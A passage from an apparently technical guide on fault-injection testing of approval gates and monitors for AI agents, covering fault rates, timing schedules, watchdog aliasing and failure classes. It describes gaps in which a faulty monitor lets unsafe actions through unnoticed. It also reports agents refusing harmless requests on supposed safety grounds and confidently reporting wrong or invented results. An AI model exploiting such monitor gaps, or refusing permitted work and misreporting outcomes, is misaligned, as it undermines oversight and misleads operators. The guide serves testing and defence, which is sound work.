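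The remaining levels should rise until the system breaks. The tester can then add levels between the last level at which the system still worked and the first at which it broke. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) used six rates from 0 to 0.5 per eligible tool step, and called 0.4 and 0.5 "high-stress". They ran 100 synthetic tasks three times at each rate with each of five error-handling methods, for a total of 9,000 runs.

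Suresh Babu and Agrawal's "high-stress" label doesn't carry over to other systems. The simplest method they tested, a fixed sequence of tool calls with no recovery, failed whenever a fault fired. It succeeded in 49.3% of the high-stress runs, so about half of those runs contained a fault. The tasks were short, with about 1.6 tool calls each under this method. A 20-step task would have the same chance of a fault at a rate of only 3.5% per step. At 30%, which they include in their normal range, fewer than one 20-step task in a thousand would finish without a fault.

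Labels can also hide a change in the types of fault. Gupta's profiles are called 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but they are set to inject faults into 0%, 7.5%, 17.5% and 27.5% of tool calls. The lightest profile contains timeouts, slow responses and empty responses. The heaviest adds suspended accounts and failures that spread from one tool to another. A curve drawn through all four would combine the effect of more faults with the effect of worse ones. The type of fault probably matters. At the 0.2 level, agents passed 79 of 80 runs when every fault was a timeout, and 75 of 80 when the tools refused requests for arriving too fast. The difference is only four runs, but a tester can avoid the problem by keeping the mix of faults the same at every level.

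### What the shape of the curve suggests

Testing at one high corruption rate and scaling the result down linearly can overestimate or underestimate the failure rate at lower corruption rates. If three monitors vote on each action and each is independently wrong with probability *p*, the majority is wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This is 21.6% at *p* = 0.3, so linear scaling would give 2.2% at *p* = 0.03, but the true figure is about 0.26%. The error is in the other direction for a gate that fails if any of 20 steps contains a fault, where *p* is the independent probability of a fault in each step. The gate fails in 99.9% of tasks at *p* = 0.3, so linear scaling would give 10% at *p* = 0.03, but the true figure is 46%.

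If task failures rise in a straight line with the corruption rate, that suggests each fault does about the same damage and nothing absorbs it. This is easiest to see at low rates, where few runs get more than one fault. At higher rates the line will usually bend, because some faults hit tasks that an earlier fault has already ruined.

A plateau at low rates suggests that something, perhaps a retry or a spare component, is absorbing the faults, but it could also mean that the faults aren't reaching their target. Uncertainty can also make a gentle slope look flat. In Plesner and colleagues' main sweep, which inverted all the marks for a problem at once, the trained model's average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean result at rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. But the 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the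 apparent plateau may well be a gentle slope.

A cliff suggests that the system has a limit, such as a maximum number of retries or the point at which a majority flips. Plesner and colleagues saw a substantial drop at corruption rates of 40% and above. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out where such a cliff should be by adding the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts to the share of right answers that it rejects. While the sum is below 1, a right answer is still more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one, and the errors mainly slow learning. Above 1, wrong answers are more likely to be rewarded, and training makes the model worse. In their experiments with a small model on Python tasks, accuracy rose below this boundary and fell above it. If the two error rates are equal, the boundary is at 50%. A model with limited training could fall behind well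 before that because the errors slow its learning.

The designer of an approval gate can often use limits in its settings to predict where its behavior will change sharply as the corruption rate rises. For example, if the gate queries the monitor three times before giving up, the tester should include rates at which three failures in a row become common.

Suresh Babu and Agrawal's results show why high rates are worth testing. They compared simple retrying with a "self-healing" method that chooses a repair to suit the type of failure. For rates from 0 to 0.3, retrying succeeded in 98.4% of runs and self-healing in 99.6%, so the two methods would have looked nearly the same if the sweep had stopped there. At the high-stress rates, the figures were 86.7% and 97.3%. The overall success rates, 94.5% and 98.8%, are averages over all six levels, so they depend on which levels the researchers chose.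 Adding tests at 0.6 would probably have lowered both.

Gupta tested only the 0 and 0.2 profiles. Success fell by 7.5% for ReAct, an agent design that alternates between reasoning and using tools, and by 10% for Reflexion, which also has the agent review its mistakes. Two points can't show whether success levels off or drops sharply as faults increase. Like the AgentChaos and MAS-FIRE scores, these results measure only whether agents finished their tasks.

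More faults don't always do more harm. When Huang and colleagues increased the share of wrong lines in each message from 40% to 60%, three of their six agent teams got better results, because the errors were so obvious that other agents noticed them and asked for corrections. These teams used GPT-3.5, so newer models may notice errors sooner. Hardware can show a similar pattern. *Hardware Versus Software Fault Injection of Modern Undervolted SRAMs* (2019), a study of memory chips running at too low a voltage, found that runs with more errors were more likely to crash than to silently produce a wrong result.

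Testing a safety mechanism only at high corruption rates can miss silent failures. A monitor that returns nonsense at every second step will probably set off an alarm, and a gate that fails closed will then hold everything. The same fault at one step in 50 might go unnoticed for months. Silent failures could therefore be most common in the middle of the sweep, and a tester who looks only at the highest rate may conclude that the gate is safe.

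### Runs in which no fault fired

The tester sets the corruption rate, but the number of faults a system encounters also depends on how many tool calls it makes. In Gupta's tests, Reflexion made an average of 1.8 extra tool calls after a fault and ReAct made 1.2. Each extra call could bring another fault, and Reflexion encountered 52 explicit errors to ReAct's 47. These additional faults may explain some of Reflexion's larger loss.

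The MCP-Injector study didn't set a fault rate per step. The injector chose a fault at the agent's first tool call, and in 91% of cases the fault was set to be permanent, so it affected every later call as well. The study ran 25 tasks on three kinds of agent software, each with two models, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 450 runs with faults. The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a 60% drop.

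No fault fired in 55 of the 450 runs. In 29 of these, the agent never called a tool. In the other 26, the injector had selected an intermittent fault, which had at most a 10% chance of firing on any call, and half of all runs had two calls or fewer. Excluding the 55 runs increases the measured loss from 60% to 67%.

Both figures can be useful. The 60% estimates what happens to an agent's work when its tools are faulty, including the times when it doesn't need them. The 67% describes only the runs in which the agent encountered a fault. But the 55 runs came disproportionately from tasks such as unit conversion, which a model can often do from memory, so they aren't a random sample. The matching fault-free runs scored 7.61, compared with 8.15 for the rest, so the two groups differed even without faults.

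Excluding proposals that never reached the fault can make the better of two systems look worse. Suppose there are 100 proposals, 40 hard to judge and 60 easy, and the fault is a damaged monitor that misjudges half of the hard ones and a tenth of the easy ones. Gate A has a simple filter that settles the easy proposals correctly and sends only the hard ones to the monitor. Gate B sends everything. Gate A makes 20 mistakes and Gate B makes 26. If the tester counts only the proposals that reached the monitor, Gate A's error rate rises from 20% to 50% (20 of 40), while Gate B's stays at 26%. Gate A now looks almost twice as bad as Gate B because the tester excluded the 60 easy proposals that Gate A's filter settled correctly.

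Social scientists have the same problem with participants who don't pay attention. Experimenters often ask a question after the treatment to check whether each participant noticed it, and drop those who fail. *A note on dropping experimental subjects who fail a manipulation check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) shows that this can cause serious bias. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) makes the more general point that researchers distort their estimates when they select cases by anything the treatment could have affected.

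The safest main result therefore includes every run to which the tester assigned a fault, whether or not the fault fired. The tester can also report how many faults fired. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) gives both counts for OpenStack, a widely used system for running cloud servers. Of 79 faults written by language models, 77 fired and 44 caused a visible failure. Of 43 faults from a rule-based tool, ProFIPy, 39 fired and 21 caused a visible failure. The failure rates are 56% and 49% across all runs, and 57% and 54% across runs in which the fault fired, so about half of the gap comes from faults that never fired.

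Testers can also avoid wasted runs without selecting on the results. *ProFIPy* (2020) describes a tool that first runs the program with no faults, records which injection points the program reaches, and then plans experiments only for those. Because the selection happens before any injection, the faults can't influence it. This method works less well for agents, which may take different steps on each run.

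For agents, another solution is to use the idle injector in the control runs. It can make its random draws as usual and record where it would have injected a fault, but change nothing. The tester can then compare the faulted runs that had at least one fault with the control runs that had at least one recorded injection point. The two kinds of run are alike up to the first such point, so the comparison is fair.

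The same reasoning doesn't extend to the number of faults, because the first fault can change how many follow. Among the completed runs in which at least one of MCP-Injector's faults fired, each additional fault was associated with a score 0.06 points higher (95% interval −0.004 to 0.12). Most of the damage came with the first fault, since it was usually permanent. The number of faults also partly reflected how long the agent kept working. Runs with wrong values in the tools' responses averaged 7.5 faults, compared with 4.2 for runs with explicit error messages, probably because an agent that notices nothing wrong keeps calling tools. One of the three kinds of agent software averaged 8.6 faults per run and the others 2.3 and 1.8, mostly because it made more calls.

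So these results don't show that extra faults are harmless. To find out whether four faults are worse than one, the tester has to assign the number of faults in advance and place them at early steps that nearly every run will reach.

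## Setting the timing: single, random and periodic faults

After choosing the corruption rate, a tester still has to decide when the faults occur. Twenty faults in a run of 1,000 steps could come 50 steps apart or on consecutive steps. If an approval gate needs ten steps to recover from a fault, the spaced faults would disable it for a total of 200 steps and the consecutive faults for about 30.

### How long a fault lasts

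Dubrova's *Design of Fault Tolerant Systems* gives the usual definitions for hardware. A permanent fault stays until someone corrects it. A transient fault appears and disappears within a very short time, as when lightning disturbs a circuit. An intermittent fault comes and goes repeatedly, as with a weak solder joint. In the approval gate, a wrong threshold in the settings is permanent, a single lost score is transient, and a monitor that times out whenever the servers are busy is intermittent.

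Not everyone uses these words the same way. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues use "intermittent" in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* for both transient hardware faults and software bugs that are hard to reproduce. A test plan is safer if it gives each fault's duration in steps or seconds.

A permanent fault can also look intermittent. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault active when it produces an error and dormant the rest of the time. The settings change that cut the agent's history to 500 words was permanent, but active only when the history was longer than that. Conversely, a brief fault can leave a lasting error. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), each faulty run has two flipped bits in one of the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. A stray particle could flip those bits in an instant,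 but every later call to the model uses the wrong number until someone reloads the weights.

A fault's duration matters because retrying, the simplest kind of recovery, works only if the fault has cleared. The injector in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) gives timeouts, network errors and locked databases a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, while six other faults, such as a refused permission, never clear. An agent that retries three times would get past 87.5% of the transient faults and none of the others. Because the injector counts retries instead of seconds, it makes agents that retry immediately look better than they should. In a real 30-second outage, three immediate retries would all fail, but one retry a minute later would work.

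A lasting fault may also be hard to notice, so it helps to vary duration and visibility separately. *When Tools Fail* (2026) tests faults that are either transient or permanent and either explicit or hidden. Agents' recovery rates were 37% lower with hidden faults than with explicit ones.

An injector can implement each kind of persistence as a schedule, as the one in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* does for tool calls. Permanent faults are easy to schedule because they start at one call and affect every later one, but they can be too harsh for comparing designs. According to *agentchaos sdk* (2026), the package page for AgentChaos, persistent injection overrides the advantages some agent designs otherwise have.

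### Five schedules

| Schedule | When the fault fires | What it is for | Example in the approval gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | Once, at a chosen step | Measuring the effect of a single fault and the recovery from it | Drop the score at step 10 |
| Random | At each step with a fixed probability | Estimating how the gate would do in ordinary use | Drop 2% of scores |
| Periodic | Every *T* steps | Finding how often faults can come before recovery breaks down, or imitating a scheduled job | Drop every 50th score |
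| Burst | Several times in a row, then not for a while | Using up retries and spares | Drop five scores in a row |
| State-triggered | When the system reaches a chosen state | Reaching rare or dangerous moments | Drop the score for the first deletion |

Bursts produce failures that random faults almost never produce. Suppose the gate requests a score from the monitor up to three times per proposal. If each attempt fails independently with a probability of 2%, all three fail for about one proposal in 125,000, whereas a burst of three failures makes all three fail every time.

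A single fault may not fire when the tester intends. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected one fault into each faulty run of a tool-using agent, aiming roughly for the middle of the task. Kraishan set the fault's position in the sequence of tool calls to half the number of user messages. The tasks had a median of five user messages, but the reference solutions had a median of seven tool calls, so the faults came early, and 42% of them fired at the first or second step.

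The timing also depended on the type of fault. Timeouts and corrupted values could affect any call and fired at a median of step 2. Missing tools and renamed parameters could fire only when the agent used a particular tool. They fired at a median of step 5, and in more than a quarter of runs they never fired. Differences between fault types may therefore partly reflect when the faults fired. Only missing tools clearly reduced recovery. With a missing tool, 39.9% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run, compared with a 63.3% match rate between two fault-free runs of the same task. Timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because renamed parameters fired just as late and had no clear effect.

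Early faults may well be realistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces failed agent runs back to the original error. In one collection of 88 runs, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. The first symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, but the longest delay was 126 steps. Delays could differ for an approval gate, but the tester should still let a run continue well beyond the fault. If the run ends ten steps after the injection, a slow failure could look like a masked fault.

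### When faults arrive before the gate has recovered

Suppose a periodic fault hits the approval gate every *T* steps. The gate takes *R* steps to recover and stops nothing while it recovers. If another fault arrives during that time, recovery starts over, perhaps because the monitor needs *R* uninterrupted steps to rebuild its record of the agent's actions.

If *R* is less than *T*, each cycle has *R* unprotected steps and *T* − *R* protected ones. Protection is therefore up for

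1 − *R*/*T*

of the time. If *R* is equal to *T* or greater, the next fault always arrives before the gate can do any work, and protection is never up.

With random faults, the gate is working at a given moment only if no fault has arrived in the last *R* steps. If each step has a 1/*T* chance of a fault, the probability of this is (1 − 1/*T*)ᴿ. When *T* is large, that is close to

exp(−*R*/*T*),

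which is the exact answer for a Poisson process, in which faults arrive independently at a constant average rate in continuous time.

For *T* = 50 and *R* = 10, protection is up 80% of the time with periodic faults and 82% with random ones, so the schedule makes little difference. For *R* = 50, protection is up 0% of the time with periodic faults and 37% with random ones. Random faults cause less downtime because some arrive close together, so their recovery periods overlap and leave longer stretches without faults elsewhere.

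Under this restart rule, evenly spaced faults do at least as much damage as any other schedule with the same average rate, so a tester who wants the worst case for a given number of faults should space them evenly. A gap of *G* steps between faults gives *G* − *R* protected steps, or none if *G* is less than *R*. If the average gap is *T*, the average number of protected steps per gap is therefore at least *T* − *R*. The periodic schedule gives exactly *T* − *R* when *R* is less than *T*, and otherwise gives zero, the lowest possible number.

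The restart rule doesn't suit every system. If recovery means loading a fresh copy of the monitor, a fault that would crash the old copy makes no difference. With *T* = 10 and *R* = 12, the gate provides no protection under the restart rule. If it instead ignores faults during recovery, the fault at step 0 disables it until step 12, and the fault at step 10 has no effect. The gate then works until the next fault at step 20, so it is up for 8 steps in every 20, or 40% of the time.

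The table gives the share of time with protection under both rules. In the burst column, five faults occur in successive steps, followed by a gap long enough to keep the average rate the same.

| Recovery and average gap | New fault during recovery | Periodic | Random | Bursts of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = 10, *T* = 50 | Restarts it | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| | Has no effect | 80% | 83% | 96% |
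| *R* = 50, *T* = 50 | Restarts it | 0% | 37% | 78% |
| | Has no effect | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| *R* = 12, *T* = 10 | Restarts it | 0% | 30% | 68% |
| | Has no effect | 40% | 45% | 76% |

When the gate ignores faults during recovery, a periodic schedule can make a slower gate look better. With *T* = 50, a gate that recovers in 50 steps is never up, because the next fault arrives just as it finishes. A gate that takes 51 steps ignores every second fault because it is still recovering, so it is up for 49 steps in every 100. Random faults avoid this problem because the share of time the gate is up is then *T*/(*T* + *R*), which falls from 50% to 49.5% as *R* rises from 50 to 51.

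A tester can find out which rule applies by injecting a second fault halfway through the recovery from the first and checking whether the recovery ends later than usual. Both rules assume a fixed recovery time, which real gates are unlikely to have.

### Recovery after the last fault

Some systems have been proved to recover from faults, but the proof usually assumes that the faults stop. A system is self-stabilising if it returns to correct operation from any state, an idea Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1974. *Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi* (2016) quotes his definition, which requires the system to reach a legitimate state within a finite number of moves.

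*Self-stabilizing Byzantine Fault-tolerant Repeated Reliable Broadcast* (Duvignau, Raynal and Schiller, 2022) explains the two properties such a proof has to establish. Convergence means that the system recovers within a finite time after the last transient fault. Closure means that once it has recovered, it keeps working correctly. This guarantee would be attractive for an approval gate because nobody would have to list every way its memory could be corrupted.

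However, the guarantee covers only faults that leave the program code intact, so it wouldn't cover a wrong threshold written into the decision rule's code. It also applies only after the last transient fault. Duvignau and colleagues treat these faults as rare and assume the last one happens before the run begins. A self-stabilising gate that needs 12 steps to recover may never protect anything if a fault restarts its recovery every 10 steps.

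Even a known limit on recovery time can be long. *Renaissance* (Canini, Salem and colleagues, 2017) presents a self-stabilising system for controlling computer networks. It recovers from an arbitrary state in a time at most proportional to *D*²*N*, where *N* is the number of machines and *D* is the largest number of links separating any two. A version that may use more memory recovers in a time proportional to *D*. The slower version is a reasonable choice if such faults occur once a year, but a poor one if they occur every hour.

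Lenzen and Loss (2026), in *Early-Stabilizing Counting*, analyse what happens when transient faults keep occurring. In their example, a group of computers can tolerate faults in just under a third of its members, and an average of nine computers suffer a transient fault in each round. With 100 computers, the limit is 33, and faults would hit more than that within about five rounds. If each computer needs 34 rounds to recover, the group is almost certain to fail, even if it is self-stabilising. Lenzen and Loss show that if recovery takes only a few rounds regardless of group size, a large enough group will almost certainly keep working for an extremely long time.

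*Available and Stabilizing 2-3 Trees* points out that self-stabilisation also doesn't limit what the system does while it recovers. A self-stabilising gate could approve every action until it has recovered. To prevent this, the designer needs a separate rule, such as holding all actions until the monitor works again.

Repeated faults can also defeat recovery in teams of language-model agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrupted the evidence that one agent passed to another, then added a protection that checked the evidence and fetched it again if the check failed. When the fault affected only the original message, the protection increased the number of successful runs from 0 to 18 out of 18. When the fault also affected the replacement, none of the 18 runs succeeded, a failure that a test with a one-off fault would have missed.

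### Aiming at a moment in the task

Zhou and colleagues also studied whether the timing of a lost message matters. They removed a request to the agent doing the work, a result returned by a tool, or the finished evidence being sent for the final decision. They compared only tasks that had succeeded without a fault.

In tests on administrative web tasks with a team of DeepSeek V4 Flash agents arranged in a line, 91% of runs succeeded after a request was lost, 72% after a result was lost and none after evidence was lost. The agent was using its tools in a loop, so it often had another chance to see a lost result. Across two team layouts, 82 of 110 runs received a later result, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs that did not receive one failed. The agent passed on its evidence after the loop had ended, so nothing could replace evidence that was lost. In a third layout, which sent the evidence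 by two routes, 94% of runs succeeded after evidence was lost.

This order of severity doesn't hold everywhere. On three of the other four groups of tasks, no run succeeded after a lost request or a lost result, while 43% to 100% succeeded after lost evidence if there was a second route. The scoring may also explain part of the effect, because some tasks counted as successful only if the expected evidence arrived. The outcome seems to depend on whether the system can still get the information after the fault. For an approval gate, losing the agent's history before the monitor scores the action may do little harm if there is time to request it again.

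To hit such moments reliably, the injector has to respond to what the system is doing. Zhang and colleagues' injector can wait for a particular input or call number. *SequenceFI* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with microservices, the small programs that work together to run a website. Its injector observes the messages between programs and fires only after certain messages have passed. In 450 trials across nine scenarios, it fired at the intended moment every time.

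Tan and colleagues use a payment to explain why this precision matters. Trying again is safe if the payment fails before the charge, but may charge the customer twice if the charge goes through and only the confirmation is lost. An approval gate could similarly carry out a money transfer command twice on one approval. They also consider the order in which replies arrive, and which of several similar calls fail. In the approval gate, a fast classifier's approval might arrive before a slower monitor's hold, or two of three voting monitors might fail together.

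A fault can be timed in too many ways to test them all. Each call between programs has four possible trigger moments, when the request is sent, when it arrives, when the reply is sent and when that arrives. A task with five calls therefore has 20 moments, and there are 5,700 ways to pick one call to corrupt and three moments that must come before the fault. With 25 calls, there are about 4 million. Tan and colleagues instead use recordings of normal runs to work out useful triggers.

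If the monitor is a language model, timing can matter even within one answer. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped bits in three models at different stages of producing an answer. The models were more vulnerable while reading the prompt and producing the first token (a word or part of a word) than later in the answer. A monitor that returns only a score runs almost entirely in those early stages, so tests on long answers could underestimate how vulnerable it is.

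In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied a monitor similar to an approval gate. It checks high-level commands to a simulated car before the car carries them out. The car must pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and keep within a fuel budget. Tsai and Hariri injected faulty commands near the points where the car decides how to reach a checkpoint, at the edges of restricted zones, and when the remaining budget was tight.

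Without a monitor, the car completed about 44% of 108 missions. A monitor that used only the current state detected 41% of the infeasible missions, but the success rate stayed at 44% because it often intervened too late. A monitor that predicted the effects of each command raised the success rate to 73%. Predicting one or two steps ahead gave success rates of only 52% and 54%, while predicting four steps ahead gave 72%. A fault injected well before the decision point might not have exposed this difference.

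All 30 mission failures that Tsai and Hariri analysed happened even though the monitor had detected a problem and switched to its fallback driving mode. The faults persisted in 18 of these failures and partly cleared in the other 12.

The study didn't inject the same faults at random places for comparison, so it doesn't establish how much the placement mattered. The 44% figure is also not an estimate of how often such a car would succeed in ordinary use, since real faults wouldn't all occur at the hardest points. For the same reason, testers should keep results from state-triggered faults separate from results at the field rate.

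### When the fault and the watchdog keep in step

A periodic fault can repeatedly hit the same kind of moment even if the tester didn't intend it. Suppose a watchdog checks the monitor at steps 0, 10, 20 and so on, and a fault stops the monitor for 3 steps in every 20. The result depends on the phase, here the number of steps between a check and the start of the next fault.

If the fault starts at step 4, it lasts through step 6 and returns at steps 24 to 26, so the monitor is working at every check. If it starts at step 9, it lasts through step 11, and the watchdog catches it at step 10, step 30 and every later recurrence. The watchdog detects every occurrence of the fault for three of the ten possible phases (0, 8 and 9) and none for the other seven.

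A longer run doesn't help, because every fault has the same phase. After a thousand faults, the tester would report a detection rate of either 0% or 100%, and the sample would seem large enough to trust. Engineers call this effect aliasing, and it can also make a car's wheels appear to stand still on film.

Changing the period to 21 solves the problem. Each fault then starts one step later relative to the checks, so ten faults cover all ten phases, and the watchdog catches three of them, or 30%. At worst, it misses seven faults in a row and catches the eighth 149 steps after the first fault started.

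If a watchdog checks every *C* steps, the number of phases that a fault with period *T* covers is *C* divided by the greatest common factor of *T* and *C*. With a check every 10 steps, a period of 25 therefore covers only two phases, and the fault still escapes every check from four of the ten possible starting points.

The agent's own routine can cause the same problem. If the agent works in cycles of 20 steps and takes its only dangerous action at the fifth step, a one-step fault that recurs every 20 steps hits that action either every time or never.

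### Choosing phases and periods

Before choosing a period, the tester should list everything in the system that repeats, such as watchdog checks, settings updates, log clean-ups and the agent's routine. The period should share no common factor other than 1 with any of these intervals. To cover every phase of a single interval, the run must last at least the period multiplied by the interval, which is 210 steps for a period of 21 steps and an interval of 10. Covering every combination of phases across several intervals can make the run impractically long. With intervals of 10 and 12 steps, for example, the combined pattern repeats only every 60 steps, so covering it takes 60 faults.

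It is often less work to draw a new phase at random for each run, with every value from 0 to *T* − 1 equally likely. With a period of 20, this gives the correct average detection rate of 30%, but each run still detects either all of its faults or none. The precision of the estimate therefore depends on the number of runs, however many faults each one contains. Even with ten runs, there is nearly a 3% chance that none detects anything.

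The tester should record the phases and use the same ones for every gate in a comparison. Suresh Babu and Agrawal generate their faults from seeds, numbers that make a random sequence repeatable. Each seed depends partly on the task and the step, so different tasks don't all get the same pattern of faults. It also depends on the error-handling method, so two methods could get different faults on the same task. Leaving the method out of the seed would match the faults more closely across methods.

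The test should include periods shorter and longer than the recovery time, which the tester can first estimate with single faults. For a gate that recovers in 10 steps and has a watchdog that checks every 10 steps, suitable periods are 7, 9, 11, 21 and 51 steps. If faults restart the recovery, protection should be active 0%, 0%, 9%, 52% and 80% of the time. If the gate ignores faults during recovery, the first two figures should be 29% and 44% instead. Results far from both predictions suggest that recovery follows a more complicated rule.

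Random phases are the wrong choice if the real fault and the watchdog follow the same timetable. A server might start both a large backup and the watchdog's check on the hour, so the backup always slows the monitor just after the check. The tester should then reproduce that phase and report it as a separate cell, because an average over all phases would hide a gap that recurs every hour. The designer can close the gap by varying the watchdog's timing. One check at a random step in each block of ten would catch about 30% of the three-step faults, whatever their phase.

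## Sorting outcomes into failure classes

An approval gate can respond to an injected fault in several ways, and only some of them are failures. To sort the responses into the classes below, a tester needs the injector's log, the gate's verdicts and alerts, and the servers' own record of the commands they ran. The tester also has to label every proposed action as safe or unsafe in advance.

| Class | What the tester observes |
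|---|---|
| Never activated | The injector's log shows that no fault took effect |
| Masked | A fault took effect and no alert followed, but every verdict, action and log entry was correct and on time |
| Detected and handled | An alert or a switch to a backup followed the fault, and every verdict, action and log entry was correct and on time |
| Legitimate action held | The gate held a command labelled safe |
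| Unsafe action allowed | The servers ran a command labelled unsafe |
| Decision too late | The verdict was right but arrived after the deadline |
| Mechanism stuck | No verdict arrived within a much longer limit, or one arrived only after someone restarted the gate |
| Record lost or false | The log lacks a command that the servers ran, or gives the wrong command, score, verdict or reason |

If the gate reports that its monitor has crashed and then holds a routine software update, the run belongs under "legitimate action held", with a note about the alert. The fault doesn't count as "detected and handled" just because the gate raised an alert.

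False records are a particular risk with language models. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 incidents in one working agent system, calls a system "fail-plausible" when it turns an internal error into coherent but false output. In four incidents, models turned material such as error logs and old alerts into confident reports of events that never happened, including software releases and platform crises. A monitor could similarly write a convincing but false reason for a score that resulted from a missing history.

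Many runs fit more than one class. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tests for one such case, where a tool returns empty or incomplete data and the agent refuses a harmless request, supposedly for safety reasons. The same failure in an approval gate would count as both a legitimate action held and a false record.

A tester can tick every class that applies to a run, but when the totals have to add up to 100%, each run should count only once, under its most serious class. A reasonable order, from most to least serious, is unsafe action allowed, record lost or false, mechanism stuck, legitimate action held, decision too late, detected and handled, masked, never activated. Lost or false records rank second because they can hide all the other failures. Suppose the monitor crashes, the gate holds a routine update and then allows the deletion of the backups, and the log shows neither decision.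 The tester ticks three classes and counts the run as "unsafe action allowed". A run in which the gate allows an unsafe action but the fault never activated also counts as "unsafe action allowed", and the second tick, for "never activated", shows that the fault wasn't the cause.

### The CRASH scale

Operating-system testers have a similar scheme, a five-point scale called CRASH. *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*, by Koopman, Sung and colleagues (1997), used it to grade the failures of five operating systems. They sent each system up to 2,059 requests, many with invalid inputs such as a deleted file.

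| CRASH class | What happens in the operating system | Nearest equivalent in the approval gate |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several programs, or the whole system, crash or hang | The gate is stuck and takes other services down with it |
| Restart | One program hangs until someone restarts it | The gate is stuck |
| Abort | One program ends abnormally | The monitor crashes, and the class depends on what the gate does next |
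| Silent | The system reports no error when it should | The gate gives a normal verdict on unreadable evidence |
| Hindering | The system reports the wrong error | The record is false |

CRASH grades how a system handles invalid inputs, so it has no separate classes for holding a safe action and allowing an unsafe one. An approval gate can make either error even when the evidence it receives is valid.

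The scale's best-known use is in Ballista, an automated testing tool that Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998) describe in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*. Ballista checks only that a function "doesn't crash, doesn't hang", so it can test hundreds of functions without a description of what each should do. It still found problems in 42% to 63% of the functions tested, depending on the operating system. But it can't find Silent or Hindering failures, because detecting them requires detailed knowledge of each function.

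Koopman and colleagues' order of severity suits an ordinary workstation. For fault-tolerant systems, they consider Restart and Silent failures among the most worrying, because their designers rely on broken parts to stop quickly and visibly. They also chose not to combine the classes into one score, since users have different needs. FTX, an operating system for high-availability computers, was the only one of the five with no Restart failures, but QNX did better on Silent ones.

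### Two gates with the same failure rate

A single failure percentage is even more misleading for an approval gate. Suppose a tester injects the same fault into two gates and tests each on 500 safe and 500 unsafe proposed actions, one per run. Both gates fail in 10% of runs, but gate A's only errors are holding 100 safe actions, while gate B's only errors are allowing 100 unsafe ones.

Now suppose the fault lasts for a month in service, during which agents propose 100,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe. At the same error rates, Gate A holds 19,980 safe actions and stops every unsafe one. Gate B holds no safe actions and allows 20 unsafe ones. Gate A now fails on 20% of all proposals and Gate B on 0.02%, so Gate B looks about a thousand times better even though it is the only gate that allowed unsafe actions.

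But if a reviewer needs two minutes to clear each action that Gate A holds, the month's holds take 666 hours, or roughly the work of four full-time staff. Gate A is worth that time only if an unsafe action does at least 999 times as much harm as a needless hold. That seems likely for deleting backups but not for sending a badly worded email. The operator can make this choice only if the tester reports the two error rates separately.

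Tests of tool-using agents benefit from the same separation. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents that had to report a count while a data service failed without an error message. With a published safeguard called Outcome Monitors, the agents gave a wrong count in 72.2% of the faulty runs, the right count in 16.6% and no count in 11.2%. Reporting only the 16.6% success rate would group runs in which the agent admitted it didn't know with runs in which it confidently gave a wrong number.

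### Deciding whether the outcome was correct

Sorting runs into classes requires an oracle, a procedure that decides whether the outcome was correct. A weak oracle can miss most of the important failures. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 records of agents at work and confirmed 170 silent failures. The paper's category of silent failure centers on work that can pass its unit tests and still break security requirements.

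The most dependable oracle is a record of the truth made in advance. The tester labels each proposal, and the injector keeps its own log of the faults. Zhang and colleagues, who built the benchmark with the overridden guardrail, stored each fault's type and location in a separate file and removed every trace of them from the records that the diagnosing models read. The injector's log shows only what the injector did, not what the fault caused, so the tester also has to check that the fault reached its target. A live agent may also respond to a fault by proposing something that nobody has labelled. Replaying a fixed list of proposals avoids this problem but doesn't test how the agent and the gate affect each other.

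Another option is to compare the faulty run with a fault-free run of the same case, which engineers call a golden run. Any difference counts as an effect of the fault. This works well for programs that do the same thing every time, but *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs* (Winter, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that it fails for programs that do several things at once. In the paper's example, four parts of a program add the numbers 0 to 3 to a list of jobs. The order doesn't matter and can change from run to run, but the comparison counts every change as an error.

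Agents vary much more. Kraishan's 63.3% match rate between two fault-free runs is an average over models, which ranged from 84.4% for one model to 41.7% for three others. A golden run can also be wrong. If the intact gate already approves a dangerous command, a faulty run that does the same will look masked.

Winter and colleagues instead check invariants, which are properties that hold in every observed fault-free run even if the runs differ in detail. They inferred these automatically, and the invariants caught between 10% and 97% of faults, depending on the program and the type of fault. Inferred invariants can be wrong, because a property may have held only by chance in the observed runs. The designer of an approval gate can write better ones by hand, such as a rule that for every command the servers ran, the log must contain an earlier approval with the same wording. This would catch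 a lost record or a late hold, but not a mistaken approval, because that still satisfies the rule.

### When people or models grade the runs

A person or a language model has to judge questions of meaning, such as whether the reason in the log fits the evidence, because labels and comparisons cannot settle them. People and language models both make mistakes.

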